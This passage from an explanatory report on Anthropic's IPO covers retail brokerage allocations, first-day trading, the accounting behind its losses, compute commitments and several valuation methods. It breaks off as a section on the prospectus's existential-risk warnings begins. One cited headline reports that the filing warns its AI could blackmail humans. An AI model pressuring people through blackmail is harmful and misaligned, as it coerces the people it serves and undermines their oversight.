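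A second limit is that public shareholders don't have voting control, as Mint notes. The price is therefore for a small stake in Anthropic's future payouts, not for the power to decide how the company is run. A buyer of the whole company, if it were for sale, might have to pay much more per share, or might think it worth less.

Even at its lowest point, a share cost 25 percent more than the $58.90 that private investors had paid in May, so the listing is strong evidence that the market valued Anthropic above its last private round. It can't settle whether the company is worth $1.3 trillion or $2.2 trillion, since the fully diluted value moved across that whole range in little more than a week. The evidence will improve as more shares become tradable. About a fifth of the existing total will be tradable by early February, if holders may sell the full amount at each fixed date, and about a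 third after the annual results. If the price holds near $121 through those releases, it will be better evidence than the price on 3 December, because far more holders will have been free to sell.

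## Retail brokerages in the SpaceX and Anthropic offerings

Individuals received about 15 percent of the shares in Anthropic's IPO and paid the same $83 as the institutions. Investors who received none had to buy on the exchange, where the stock opened at $111.50. Individuals usually get 5 to 10 percent of a large American offering, though SpaceX had given them about 20 percent in June. Both companies sold these shares largely through ordinary brokerages, which set their own rules for which customers got shares and what happened to those who sold early.

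### From a request to a share

A customer first tells the brokerage how many shares they want. This request, called an "indication of interest" or a "conditional offer to buy", becomes an order only after the company sets the price. The brokerage adds up its customers' requests and sends the total to the company and its banks, which decide how much of the offering to reserve for individuals and how much of that each brokerage gets. Shiv Verma, Robinhood's chief financial officer, called the competition between brokerages "a food fight" in an interview that NDTV Profit published. Each brokerage then divides its shares among its customers, usually before trading begins the next day.

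Anthropic named six American platforms: Charles Schwab, Fidelity, Robinhood, SoFi, Morgan Stanley's E*TRADE, and TradePMR, a Robinhood unit that serves financial advisers. It also named dozens of intermediaries in 14 other countries, according to Infobae. The countries were Australia, Canada, Japan, Switzerland, the United Kingdom and nine members of the European Economic Area. JPMorgan led the American retail sale and Citigroup led the international one.

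The price can change after a customer requests shares. Robinhood's *Why didn't I get the requested IPO shares?* explains that customers must confirm again only if the final price is more than 20 percent outside the proposed range. Anthropic's $83 was 6 percent above the top of its range, so a Robinhood request stood unless the customer cancelled it. Schwab requires every customer to confirm by 7 a.m. the day after pricing (Daniel, 2026, *How to Invest in IPOs at Schwab*), and customers who missed that deadline got no shares.

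The brokerages also have different rules on who can take part and on "flipping", the sale of IPO shares soon after trading starts. Robinhood's *How to sign up for IPO Access*, Fidelity's *Stock FAQs*, SoFi's *Investing in IPOs* and similar pages list these rules. Fidelity used to require $100,000 or $500,000 in assets, depending on the offering. It accepted $2,000 for SpaceX and cut its standard minimum to $25,000 in October, according to Protos' *Fidelity says poorer people can access more IPOs*.

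| Brokerage | Who can ask for shares | What an early sale can cost |
|---|---|---|
| Robinhood | Most customers, but not through retirement or custodial accounts | Within 30 days: no IPOs for 60 days |
| Fidelity | Customers with at least $25,000 in qualifying assets | Within 15 days: no IPOs for 180 days, then 365 days, then ever |
| SoFi | Customers with at least $3,000 in their accounts (the page is undated) | Within 30 days: the same three bans as Fidelity. Before day 120: possibly a $50 fee |
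| Schwab | Customers above an unpublished minimum of liquid net worth | Terms vary by offering |
| E*TRADE | US residents with an eligible account, including retirement accounts | Within 30 days: possible loss of access, at the brokerage's discretion |
| TradePMR | US clients of participating financial advisers | Within 30 days: possible loss of access for the client or the adviser's whole firm |

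All customers must also answer questions about their ties to the securities industry. FINRA, the industry's self-regulatory body, generally bars brokerage employees, portfolio managers and their immediate families from buying in IPOs.

When requests exceed supply, Fidelity and E*TRADE both favour wealthier customers. Fidelity ranks customers by their assets and the revenue they bring in, regardless of how many shares they requested. E*TRADE allocates shares in proportion to the size of each request, counting only what the customer can pay for (E*TRADE, 2026). Asking for 1,000 Anthropic shares instead of 100 would therefore have gained a customer nothing at Fidelity. At E*TRADE it could have brought ten times as many shares, but only if the customer had $83,000 available.

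Robinhood's page describes a random draw that doesn't depend on customers' wealth. But in both offerings, Robinhood gave at least one share to every eligible customer who asked, so it can't have relied on a draw alone.

Customers can still sell under these rules, but they risk losing access to later offerings. Brokerages have a reason to enforce the rules because, according to Robinhood, underwriters may exclude a brokerage that allows flipping. The length of a ban could determine whether a customer can take part in OpenAI's IPO. Reuters reports that OpenAI plans to reserve IPO shares for individuals, and people expect it to list in the first half of 2027. A 60-day ban for selling on Anthropic's first day would end in January 2027, but a 180-day ban would last until 18 May.

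### How much of each request the customers received

SpaceX planned to reserve as much as 30 percent of its offering for individuals, according to The Straits Times' *Retail investors build big dreams on small slices of SpaceX*. Verma later said the company had wanted to allocate 15 to 20 percent. Both accounts could be right if 30 percent was a ceiling. The final figure was about 20 percent, according to Bloomberg's *SpaceX investors at US retail brokers got at least one IPO share*.

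Anthropic planned to reserve 15 to 20 percent of its offering for individual investors and settled on 15 percent. Hughes reports in *Anthropic's IPO attracts $120 billion in retail demand, surpassing SpaceX* that individuals had ordered $115 billion to $120 billion of shares. Dividing the value of the shares reserved for them by the value of their orders gives the average fraction of an order that was filled.

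| | SpaceX, June | Anthropic, November |
|---|---|---|
| Planned portion for individuals | up to 30% | 15 to 20% |
| Final portion | about 20% | about 15% |
| Value at the offer price | $15 billion to $17 billion | $12 billion to $14 billion |
| Individuals' orders | over $100 billion | $115 billion to $120 billion |
| Average part of a request received | at most 15 to 17% | 10 to 12% |
| Robinhood customers who asked | 855,424 | over 360,000, including TradePMR's |

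The value ranges depend on whether the reported percentage includes the extra shares that went to the underwriters. Orders from individuals, like those from institutions, probably overstate real demand, at least where the brokerage rewards large requests.

Allocations varied widely between customers. In SpaceX's offering, British individuals received about $364 million of shares, more than a third of the nearly $1 billion they ordered. Individuals elsewhere in Europe received about a quarter of what they ordered. South Korean clients of Mirae Asset Securities received nothing, even though Mirae was one of the underwriters. On Reddit, one American reported receiving 10 of the 555 shares they requested, and another reported receiving 85 of 1,000.

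Anthropic attracted more money from individuals than SpaceX, even though fewer than half as many people asked for shares through Robinhood. Some of the difference probably came from wealthy clients of banks, who also count as "retail", so a large retail portion need not mean many small investors. JPMorgan's part of the sale covered rich individuals and private-banking clients as well as brokerage platforms, according to Randall (2026), in *Anthropic IPO opens retail access to AI at scale*. Anthropic also raised about $3 billion in Japan, which would be a fifth to a quarter of the retail portion if all of it came from individuals.

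### A request for 100 shares

Suppose a Robinhood customer asked for 100 Anthropic shares, expecting to pay up to $8,300, and received a tenth of them, which was the average allocation. The customer paid $830 for 10 shares and could sell them at any time, but might lose access to IPOs for 60 days by selling before about 19 December.

| Moment | Share price | Value of 10 shares | Gain or loss |
|---|---|---|---|
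| Open, 19 November | $111.50 | $1,115.00 | +$285.00 |
| Low, 25 November | $73.85 | $738.50 | −$91.50 |
| Close, 3 December | $121.04 | $1,210.40 | +$380.40 |

The small allocation limited the loss as well as the gain. If the customer had bought the other 90 shares at the opening price, all 100 would have cost $10,865, or $108.65 each, so the allocation would have lowered the average cost only slightly. Those 100 shares would have been worth 32 percent less than they cost at the low and 11 percent more on 3 December.

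A customer who sold at the open made a certain $285 and risked at most two months without access to IPOs, so the choice depended on how much the customer valued future offerings. Fidelity's 15-day period ended in the first days of December, so its customers could sell near the 3 December price with almost no downside. Anthropic's insiders could sell some shares on the first day and may sell more on 15 December, when a Robinhood customer with a single share still risks a ban for selling.

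### What individuals did on the first day

Vanda Research, which tracks individual investors' trading, estimated that they traded $772 million of Anthropic shares on the first day. That was more than the $669 million for SpaceX and the most for any IPO debut in its data, which begin in 2012. But purchases made up a smaller share of the trading, 53.9 percent compared with 58.8 percent for SpaceX, according to Freedom Bunker's *A Different Retail From The One That Showed Up For SpaceX* (2026), a republished post from a market blog. That means individuals bought about $416 million of Anthropic shares and sold about $356 million.

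| First day | Bought | Sold | Net purchases |
|---|---|---|---|
| SpaceX | $393 million | $276 million | $118 million |
| Anthropic | $416 million | $356 million | $60 million |

Vanda tracked about $19 million of net buying of Anthropic in the first half hour, then $2 million or $3 million in each of the next two. SpaceX had still drawn $20 million or more at that stage. Individuals also sold other AI shares to pay for Anthropic, most of all those of the chipmaker AMD, according to Bloomberg's *Retail Investors Dive Into Both Sides of the Anthropic Trade* (2026).

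Individuals appear to have kept most of their allocated shares, although the blog concluded that they "didn't stay very long". They had received about 147 million shares, and the $356 million in sales equals only 3.2 million to 3.7 million shares at that day's opening or closing price. Even if every sale came from someone with an IPO allocation, individuals sold about 2.5 percent of their allocation. Vanda probably misses many sales by foreign and private-bank clients, but even if the true figure were several times higher, individuals would still have kept most of their shares.

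These estimates are rough. Before Anthropic's listing, Vanda forecast $250 million of net purchases, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO country-wise broker list across markets*. During the session, Vanda expected net purchases of $80 million to $90 million and total trading of $1.4 billion, which was nearly twice its later figure for total trading. Reuters reported $453 million of net purchases on SpaceX's first day, almost four times the number Vanda now uses. The finding that individuals were less eager to buy Anthropic than SpaceX is better supported than any of the dollar amounts. A plausible reason is that Anthropic opened 34 percent above its offer price, compared with 11 percent for SpaceX.

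### Why a company would want individual shareholders

One reason is that individuals may pay more. Harrison Rolfes, an analyst at the research firm PitchBook, said in *Anthropic weighs up to 20% of IPO for retail* (Dina, 2026) that individual money is "less sensitive to price" and lets banks charge more than institutions alone would support. Suppose institutions would buy all 100 shares of a small offering at $78 but only 80 of them at $83. If individuals will buy the other 20 at either price, the company can charge every buyer $83, including the institutions, and raise $8,300 instead of $7,800.

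Anthropic probably did not need this help. Institutions had ordered well over $500 billion of shares, and more than half of the roughly 1,200 that placed orders received none. Even if most of those orders were exaggerated, the banks could probably have sold the whole offering at $83 without individuals. If institutions had refused to pay that price, the banks would also probably have given individuals the full 20 percent, but they gave them 15. The argument may hold better for an offering that professionals are reluctant to buy.

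Companies may also want their customers to be shareholders. Rebecca Kacaba, who runs DealMaker, a platform for raising money from individuals, told InvestmentNews that companies see the value of a "fan and user base that is also bought in". DealMaker benefits if more companies share this view. In 2024, Elon Musk promised to give individual investors, especially Tesla shareholders, priority in his companies' future listings as a reward for loyalty.

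In 2021, many on Wall Street doubted that individual investors would keep the shares they bought in IPOs. Reena Aggarwal, a finance professor at Georgetown University, said the market considered them "more likely to flip", according to Moneycontrol's *Robinhood Shares End More Than 8% Lower In Grim Stock Market Debut*. Robinhood had reserved 20 to 35 percent of its own IPO for its users, and its shares fell from $38 to $34.82 on the first day. Selling to individuals at the offer price also reduces first-day demand on the exchange, because some of them would otherwise have bought there and pushed the price up. This hurts the first-day gain but doesn't obviously hurt the company. Shares in SpaceX and Anthropic both rose by 17 to 19 percent on their first day despite large retail portions.

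### Wider access or a transfer of risk

Brokerages argue that individuals should be able to buy on the same terms as institutions. Verma says that individuals account for 20 to 25 percent of the stock market and should get a large part of each offering. Anthropic's first day supports his case, since an individual who bought at the offer price paid 26 percent less than one who had to wait for the opening trade. In 2021, SoFi's chief executive, Anthony Noto, described IPO access as a way for customers to build a diversified, long-term portfolio. But the brokerages also gain customers and trading from IPO access. Fidelity lowered its minimum weeks before Anthropic's offering, after a September with only five American IPOs.

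Critics think the old barriers protected people. Barbara Roper, then at the Consumer Federation of America, told S&P Global (2021) that an IPO was not "anything a good financial adviser would recommend to the typical retail investor", who would do better with low costs and a sensible mix of assets. But a minimum balance is a crude protection, because someone with $500,000 may know no more about AI companies than someone with $25,000, even if they can usually bear the loss more easily.

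The way shares are allocated poses a further danger. Professionals study each offering and order heavily when it looks cheap, so individuals receive little of what they request in good offerings and much of it in bad ones. Economists call this the winner's curse. Suppose someone requests $1,000 of shares in each of two IPOs. The first rises 20 percent, but the person receives only a tenth of the request and gains $20. The second falls 20 percent after professionals avoid it, and the person receives the full amount and loses $200. The customer loses $180 overall, even though the average return on the two stocks is zero. The small allocations in SpaceX and Anthropic are consistent with this pattern, since both offerings were sought after. A customer who then accepts every IPO the brokerage proposes is likely to do worse than those two results suggest.

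The record of large offerings partly supports the critics. By October, the average American IPO of 2026 was trading below its offer price. International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO* cites an analysis of the ten largest American IPOs since 2006, in which the average stock fell 32 percent below its offer price at some point in its first year. That figure measures the lowest point, not where the shares ended up. Anthropic's shares, for example, fell below their offer price within a week but soon recovered.

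Buyers on the exchange have often done worse than those who got an allocation. SpaceX closed below its $150 opening price on more than half of its first 110 trading days, according to a Morningstar analysis cited in Asianet Newsable's *ANT Stock’s Debut Could Be A Blockbuster*. All of these figures track share prices, but an individual's return also depends on how many shares the brokerage granted them in each offering and when they sold. Brokerages have those records for SpaceX and Anthropic, and could use them to show whether wider access made their customers richer.

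## What Anthropic is worth: three ways to value it

Anyone deciding whether $83 was a good price for an Anthropic share could start with the company's accounts, first published in its prospectus. Revenue was $386 million in 2024, $4.58 billion in 2025 and $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026. In an amendment on 2 November, Anthropic reported revenue of $17.0 billion for the third quarter. The accounts also show a net loss of $80.7 billion for the first half of 2026 and an operating profit for the second quarter. Both figures are correct, but an analyst who misreads the loss will greatly undervalue the company.

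### How a rising share price became a loss

Operating profit or loss is revenue minus the costs of running the business, such as staff, computing and marketing. The table combines the half-year accounts with first-quarter revenue from Fortune (2026) and later results from *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026). The other first- and second-quarter figures are calculated by subtraction.

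| 2026 | Revenue | Operating profit or loss | As a part of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| First quarter | $4.7 billion | −$1,667 million | −35% |
| Second quarter | $11.6 billion | +$974 million | +8% |
| Third quarter | $17.0 billion | −$567 million | −3% |

The net loss also includes items outside operations. A very large one came from convertible notes, which Anthropic had sold to raise part of its money. These are loans that the lender can exchange for shares. Suppose a lender provides $10 million and can take one million shares instead of repayment. At $10 a share, the company owes about $10 million. If the share price rises to $50, the company owes shares worth $50 million and must record the $40 million increase as a loss, although it has paid nothing.

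Anthropic's share price rose from $25.91 in February to $58.90 in May. Such increases account for $72.4 billion of the first-half loss, whereas a fall in the company's value would have produced an accounting profit.

The notes cost the other shareholders money, because the lenders will get shares worth far more than they paid. A fully diluted share count already includes those shares, so using that count and also subtracting the $72.4 billion counts the same cost twice. thezvi therefore treats the notes as already converted.

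Some coverage attributed the losses to computing costs. A Reuters story quoted in *Anthropic’s IPO Prospectus Is a Fucking Doozy* (Gruber, 2026) warned that the cost of Anthropic's plans would be "staggering" and immediately cited its $42 billion net loss for 2025. Computing costs can't explain the $80.7 billion loss in the first half of 2026, because they totaled only $8.9 billion.

Subtracting the $72.4 billion leaves a loss of $8.4 billion. Aswath Damodaran, a finance professor at New York University whose company valuations are widely followed, calls this an operating loss in *The Anthropic Prospectus Arrives* (2026). He seems to have mislabelled it, because the filing's operating loss for the half-year was only $693 million, according to Financial Express. The other $7.7 billion must come from outside operations, for example from interest, other financing charges or tax.

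Anthropic took in $3.9 billion more than it spent in the first half of the year, thezvi reports. By the end of June it had raised $141.1 billion since its founding and still held $131.7 billion.

Anthropic made a small operating loss in the third quarter because it paid $5 billion for short-term computing capacity. An "adjusted" version of that quarter shows a profit margin of 11 percent, but adjusted figures usually leave out share awards to staff, which dilute shareholders, so the unadjusted loss is the safer figure to use. Gruber had written in September that Anthropic would never claim in writing to be profitable. Four weeks later, Anthropic claimed a profit for the second quarter in its prospectus, and the amendment then showed the third-quarter loss.

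Anthropic spent at least two thirds of its computing bill on training, research and internal use. Serving customers cost $2.4 billion in the first half, which left about 85 cents of each dollar of revenue, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*. Marketing and fees to cloud companies that resell Claude bring this down to 66 cents.

Anthropic would look very profitable if it stopped training new models, but probably not for long. PitchBook's *Anthropic* (2026) estimates that a lead on benchmarks, the standard tests of AI models, has a half-life of six to twelve months. Research is therefore closer to a running cost than to an optional investment.

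### $900 billion of commitments, and customers who can leave

Anthropic has promised to pay $900.9 billion, mostly for computing, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). Of this, $70.7 billion falls due in the twelve months from October 2026, and Anthropic expects to incur $451.6 billion by the end of 2030.

Earlier reports gave lower totals. Reuters counted $518 billion from a confidential draft, and MarketWatch reached $807 billion by adding up individual deals, as IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* explains. The first public prospectus left the official table blank. The current total excludes another $150 billion to $175 billion that Anthropic may pay under contracts without fixed amounts, according to National Law Review's *Anthropic’s S-1*.

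The payments due in the first year slightly exceed $68 billion, which is a year of revenue at the third-quarter pace. Anthropic has cash to cover a shortfall. It held $131.7 billion in June and raised about $118 billion, before fees, from the listing and the private placement. But the payments grow, averaging about $117 billion a year from October 2027 to the end of 2030 if the $451.6 billion includes the first year's payments. Computing cost 48% of revenue in the second quarter. To hold that ratio, Anthropic would need revenue of about $244 billion a year, three and a half times the third-quarter pace.

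Anthropic has committed to spending billions of dollars on compute, but its customers can leave at any time, according to Kahn (2026), *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*. NDTV's *IPO-Bound Anthropic Warns Of 'Existential Risks To Humanity'* reports that five customers supplied 25 percent of revenue in the first nine months of 2026, or about $8 billion, and that only 250 were spending more than $10 million a year.

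Anthropic reports net revenue retention of about 900 percent, meaning that existing customers as a group spend nine times what they did a year earlier. Companies that increased their use of Claude this quickly may be able to cut it just as fast.

### By multiples of revenue

The quickest way to value a company is to multiply its revenue by a multiple, the price investors pay per dollar of revenue at other companies. For Anthropic, the choice of revenue figure matters more than the choice of multiple. "Trailing" revenue is revenue from the past twelve months. A "run rate" is revenue from a recent month or quarter, annualised. The table uses fully diluted values, the higher of the two counts explained earlier.

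| Revenue measure | Revenue | Multiple at the $83 offer ($1.51 trillion) | Multiple on 3 December ($2.20 trillion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar 2025 | $4.6 billion | 329 | 480 |
| Twelve months to September 2026 | about $35 billion | 43 | 63 |
| Third quarter × 4 | $68 billion | 22 | 32 |
| Forecast for 2028 | $190–200 billion | about 8 | 11 to 12 |

The same offer price is therefore 329 or 8 times revenue, depending on which revenue figure is used. For a company with steady sales, the first three rows would be nearly equal. Anthropic's trailing figure understates current sales because it includes the last quarter of 2025, when the company was much smaller. The run rate assumes that customers will keep spending at the latest quarter's rate for a full year, which Anthropic can't guarantee.

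A run rate can also hide a slowdown. Anthropic's run rate was reportedly $65 billion at the end of July, or $5.4 billion a month. Revenue averaged $5.7 billion a month over the third quarter. Unless the two figures use different definitions, sales grew little after July. Damodaran blames the slower quarter on gains by OpenAI, a shortage of computing capacity and customers moving to cheaper open models.

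These ratios can easily go wrong. Before the filing, ION Analytics assumed that Anthropic's 2025 revenue was $10 billion and calculated that a $2 trillion valuation would be 200 times revenue. According to the prospectus, revenue was less than half that, so the multiple would have been 436.

According to an article carried by Euronext, investors who wanted to justify a high price looked ahead to 2028 because rapid growth makes any multiple of past revenue look absurd. The 2028 revenue forecast of $190 billion to $200 billion assumes that revenue nearly triples from the third-quarter pace. The multiple investors apply to that forecast is a guess, since no comparable AI company has a long trading history.

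The closest comparison is OpenAI. It had about $10 billion of revenue in the third quarter, and its private investors valued it at $1.25 trillion, or 31 times that revenue annualized. The offer price valued Anthropic at only 22 times, even though it had more revenue and a much smaller operating loss. By 3 December Anthropic's multiple had risen to 32, about the same as OpenAI's. But OpenAI struggled to fill the round that set its multiple, so the similarity is weak evidence that Anthropic's December price was reasonable.

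Multiples can also change quickly. Some investors cut their valuation of Anthropic from about $2 trillion to $1.5 trillion within a week in October, after the company gave them a first look at its finances, according to *Anthropic IPO filing to put AI investment boom to the test*. Based on the third-quarter revenue pace, the multiple fell from 29 times revenue to 22. A multiple combines investors' views of growth, margins and risk, so the fall doesn't show which of those views changed.

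### By discounted cash flow

Damodaran made those assumptions explicit. Two days after the prospectus came out, he valued Anthropic's equity at $1.475 trillion by discounting its expected future cash flows. He counted about $100 billion of expected IPO proceeds as cash and treated the present value of the computing commitments as debt, according to NDTV Profit's *What Is Anthropic Really Worth?*.

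He assumes Anthropic's revenue reaches $1 trillion in 2036. That takes just under four doublings from the third-quarter pace, or about one every two and a half years. He expects the market for AI products to reach $5 trillion or more, so Anthropic's share would be at most a fifth.

To estimate the profit margin, he splits the market in two. The best models could have margins close to 40 percent, like top business software, while cheap and open models would have margins of about 10 percent. If three quarters of Anthropic's revenue comes from the best models, the average margin is 0.75 × 40 + 0.25 × 10 = 32.5 percent. He subtracts five percentage points for the cost of regulation, which leaves 27.5 percent.

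Damodaran also assumes that each dollar invested adds three dollars of yearly revenue, so growing revenue from $35 billion to $1 trillion takes about $320 billion of investment. He discounts the resulting cash flows at 9.74 percent a year.

These inputs allow a rough version of his calculation. Revenue of $1 trillion at a 27.5 percent margin gives an operating profit of $275 billion in 2036. This version also uses a 25 percent tax rate and growth of 4 percent a year after 2036, neither of which is Damodaran's figure. After tax and the investment needed for that growth, about $193 billion a year is left for investors. That growing stream is worth 193/(0.0974 − 0.04), or $3.36 trillion, in 2036. Discounted over ten years, that is $1.33 trillion today. Nearly all the value therefore comes from cash flows more than ten years away.

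Changing one input at a time shows how much each matters.

| Change to the rough model | Value today of the cash after 2036 |
|---|---|
| No change | $1.33 trillion |
| Each dollar invested brings $2 of revenue, not $3 | $1.28 trillion |
| Discount rate of 11%, not 9.74% | $0.97 trillion |
| Operating margin of 20%, not 27.5% | $0.94 trillion |
| Revenue of $500 billion, not $1 trillion | $0.66 trillion |

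Revenue matters most, and Damodaran agrees. If revenue gets close to $1 trillion, "everything else gets taken care of," he said in a podcast quoted by Asianet Newsable's *Aswath Damodaran Valued Anthropic At $77 A Share*. Profit is revenue times margin, so a 10 percent shortfall in either reduces profit by the same amount, but revenue is far less certain. It varies by a factor of 7.5 across his three scenarios, while the margin varies by a factor of about four. The scenarios come from Mint's *Anthropic IPO mega valuation*, and the profits in the table are calculated from them.

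| In 2036 | Worst case | Base case | Best case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $200 billion | $1 trillion | $1.5 trillion |
| Operating margin | near 10% | 27.5% | 40% |
| Operating profit | about $20 billion | $275 billion | $600 billion |
| Value of the equity today | −$373 billion | $1.475 trillion | $4.04 trillion |

The worst case is negative because the debt stays the same even if the business shrinks. Damodaran values the computing leases at nearly $500 billion. If the business is worth less than it owes, shareholders get nothing, but they don't have to pay the difference, and the landlords and lenders take that loss. Since a share can't be worth less than zero, the worst case counts as zero for a shareholder when the scenarios are averaged. If the worst and best cases each have a quarter chance and the base case has a half, the average is $1.75 trillion, rather than the $1.65 trillion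 that comes from using −$373 billion for the worst case.

Those weights are invented, and a different chance of failure would change the result a lot. In a simpler model with one forecast and nothing left for shareholders after failure, a 10 percent chance of failure reduces the value of the shares by 10 percent, which would cut Damodaran's base case from $1.475 trillion to $1.33 trillion. Also raising the discount rate to account for the same risk would count it twice.

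Shortly after the IPO, Damodaran lowered his estimate to about $1.35 trillion, or $77 a share, because he expected higher computing costs and more regulation. He said it "terrifies" him to be so close to a banker's price, since he wants to buy well below his own estimate. The shares traded under $77 on 25 November but closed 57 percent above that price on 3 December.

Ludovic Phalippou, who writes on the valuation of private companies, thinks the exercise is futile. *Anthropic at $1.4 Trillion?* (Phalippou, 2026) argues that nobody can know the inputs for a company whose main product barely existed a few years ago, even if the arithmetic is faultless. Damodaran's range, from below zero to $4 trillion, supports him. But his objection is stronger against treating $1.475 trillion as a measurement than against the model itself. A buyer who disagrees with the model still has to reject a particular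 assumption, such as a one-fifth share of a $5 trillion market.

Phalippou finds valuation more useful in private equity, where a buyer sets a target return and works out the most it can pay and still earn that return. For a listed share, the same calculation can start from the price and work out the return.

### Backwards from the price

Suppose the company is worth $1.5 trillion today, pays out nothing for ten years and creates no new shares. Investors who want a return of r a year then need it to be worth 1.5 × (1 + r)¹⁰ trillion dollars in 2036. Dividing by the price that investors will then pay for a dollar of yearly profit, the "exit multiple", gives the profit Anthropic must earn:

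profit in 2036 = $1.5 trillion × (1 + r)¹⁰ ÷ exit multiple

Today's market is a guide to which multiple to use. In August, companies in the Nasdaq-100 traded at 34 times their past year's profits and 25 times their expected profits, according to Gerut (2026). A company that has finished its fastest growth would probably trade at a lower multiple.

| Required return | Profit needed at 20 times | At 25 times | At 34 times |
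|---|---|---|---|
| 8% | $162 billion | $130 billion | $95 billion |
| 10% | $195 billion | $156 billion | $114 billion |
| 12% | $233 billion | $186 billion | $137 billion |

The 8 percent row is probably too generous. thezvi notes that Anthropic's junior debt was trading at a yield of about 8.5 percent. Part of that yield covers the risk of default, but shareholders get paid after lenders and should want a higher return.

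For investors to earn 10 percent a year with the shares priced at 25 times earnings in 2036, Anthropic would need an after-tax profit of $156 billion that year. Apple earned $112 billion in its 2025 financial year and Microsoft earned $102 billion. Nvidia had revenue of $81.6 billion in a single quarter this spring, according to Wang and Chen. At that rate, it would earn $163 billion a year if it kept half of its revenue as profit. Anthropic, which made an operating loss in the third quarter, would therefore have to earn about as much in 2036 as the most profitable technology companies do now.

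With Damodaran's margin and a 25 percent tax rate, Anthropic would need revenue of about $755 billion, eleven times the third-quarter pace, to earn $156 billion of profit. If the share count grows by 2 percent a year, it would need $190 billion of profit to give today's owners the same return. At the 3 December price, which values the company at $2.2 trillion fully diluted, it would need $228 billion even if the share count doesn't grow.

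PitchBook made a similar calculation for the May valuation of $965 billion. It found that Anthropic would need revenue of $345 billion to $450 billion by 2030, with a gross margin (the share of revenue left after the cost of serving customers) of 40 to 50 percent. The filing suggests a gross margin of about 85 percent, so the company may need less revenue than PitchBook estimated. But much of that margin pays for research, a cost that PitchBook's range doesn't show.

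A profit of $156 billion is enormous, but ordinary businesses have come close to it by selling phones and chips. The arithmetic therefore doesn't support Gruber's argument that the price makes sense only if Anthropic is about to win a race to a "godlike" superintelligence. His argument is stronger after allowing for the chance of failure. If investors see an even chance that the shares end up worthless, the company must earn $311 billion in the successful case to justify the price. If they see a one-in-four chance of success, it must earn $622 billion, slightly more than the pre-tax profit in Damodaran's best case.

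### The argument over a bubble

In May 2026, Wang and Chen proposed a method for assessing whether there is an AI bubble. They divide the AI business into layers, from chips and data centres to models and applications, because one layer can be overpriced while another is not. Their method combines valuation, tests of price movements, measures of public excitement and a check on whether spending on equipment pays for itself.

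Their valuation measure is the logarithm of the market price minus the logarithm of estimated value, so it is zero when the two are equal. With Damodaran's $77 as the estimate, the measure was 0.08 at Anthropic's offer price, −0.04 at the low of 25 November and 0.45 on 3 December. With his best case, it was −0.61 on 3 December, so the sign depends on which scenario the analyst believes.

Tests of price movements avoid estimating value. The best known, called SADF and GSADF, ask whether a price is growing explosively. They fit the equation

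change in log price = α + β × (previous log price) + noise

to many stretches of the price history. If β is zero, the price wanders at random. If β is clearly positive, the higher the price gets, the faster it grows, which ordinary news about profits shouldn't cause for long. SADF fixes the starting date and extends the end, while GSADF also moves the starting date, so it can find several bubbles in one series. Another method, LPPL, looks for growth faster than exponential, with swings that come closer and closer together as a crash approaches. Wang and Chen also discuss a version that adds a measure of hype in news and other text.

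None of these methods can show much about Anthropic yet, because by 3 December its shares had traded on only ten days, and before that they had a new price only every few months. A positive result wouldn't prove a bubble either, because a price can grow explosively while investors learn that a technology is better than they thought. Wang and Chen present their own statistical work as an illustrative design. They rely instead on published figures for revenue, adoption and spending to conclude that AI is a real technological revolution with "localized bubble dynamics".

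They put highly valued private model developers among the bubble-like segments, along with AI applications that earn little profit and speculative data centres. They see the large listed suppliers of chips and computing as less bubble-like, because these companies already earn large profits. Anthropic was still private when they wrote, and its revenue has since grown enough to support some of the optimism. Between the May funding round and 3 December, the share price doubled, while the most recently reported quarterly revenue rose from $4.7 billion to $17.0 billion. In a pure bubble, the price would more likely have risen faster than revenue. The comparison makes the company look slightly better than it should, since investors in May already expected second-quarter revenue to be more than twice that of the first quarter.

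Evidence from earlier booms supports both sides. Research cited by Wang and Chen found that a crash is more likely after a sharp rise in an industry's share prices, but average returns are not necessarily lower. Many internet companies of the late 1990s were worth far less than their price even though the internet transformed the economy. So an investor can believe that AI will matter as much as Anthropic hopes and still think Anthropic's shares are overpriced, especially if they expect competition to pass the gains on to customers.

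### Transformation and catastrophe in the numbers

Anthropic predicts in its prospectus that AI will change the economy more than industrialisation, electricity and the internet did. A revenue multiple reflects that belief only to the extent that investors in similar companies share it. Damodaran includes part of it, because his $5 trillion market depends on AI replacing highly paid office workers instead of only helping them. But even in his best case, Anthropic is a very profitable software company with revenue of $1.5 trillion. That case leaves out an economy that grows several times faster than today's, and AI that improves itself without human help, which thezvi considers the core of Anthropic's business plan.

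A valuation can account for smaller safety problems through its ordinary inputs. In Lauricella, *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky*, the PitchBook analyst Harrison Rolfes traces the effect of an AI safety incident through legal liability, new regulation, security costs, delayed models and lost trust. Damodaran's five points for regulation cover some of these effects and would cost Anthropic $50 billion in 2036.

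Anthropic might also choose to earn less. Its *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) states that the company must balance shareholders' financial interests against the interests of people its conduct affects and its purpose of developing AI for humanity's long-term benefit. Holding back a model for a year could cost the company billions, and a valuation that extends today's growth doesn't account for that possibility.

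Damodaran's worst case, in which revenue stops at $200 billion, is a commercial failure and doesn't include a disaster that destroys the company or its customers. An investor can add one to the reverse calculation. A 2 percent chance each year of a disaster that makes the shares worthless raises the profit needed in 2036, if no disaster happens, from $156 billion to $190 billion. If humanity went extinct, thezvi points out, Anthropic's shares and bonds would perform identically. The risk of extinction therefore gives an investor no reason to prefer one to the other, however likely it is.

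## The prospectus that warned of existential risk

Anthropic's prospectus described outcomes far worse than Damodaran's worst case, in which the business stopped growing. Risk factors fill 93 of the filing's 335 pages, according to an Associated Press story in Mint, while SpaceX's filled 38 of more than 250. They run to over 70,000 words, according to International Business Times UK's *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Its AI Could Blackmail Humans*. Their wording is more unusual than their length. Jay Ritter, a finance professor at the University of Florida, pointed out in CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* that long lists of risks are common in IPO filings.

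### What Anthropic wrote

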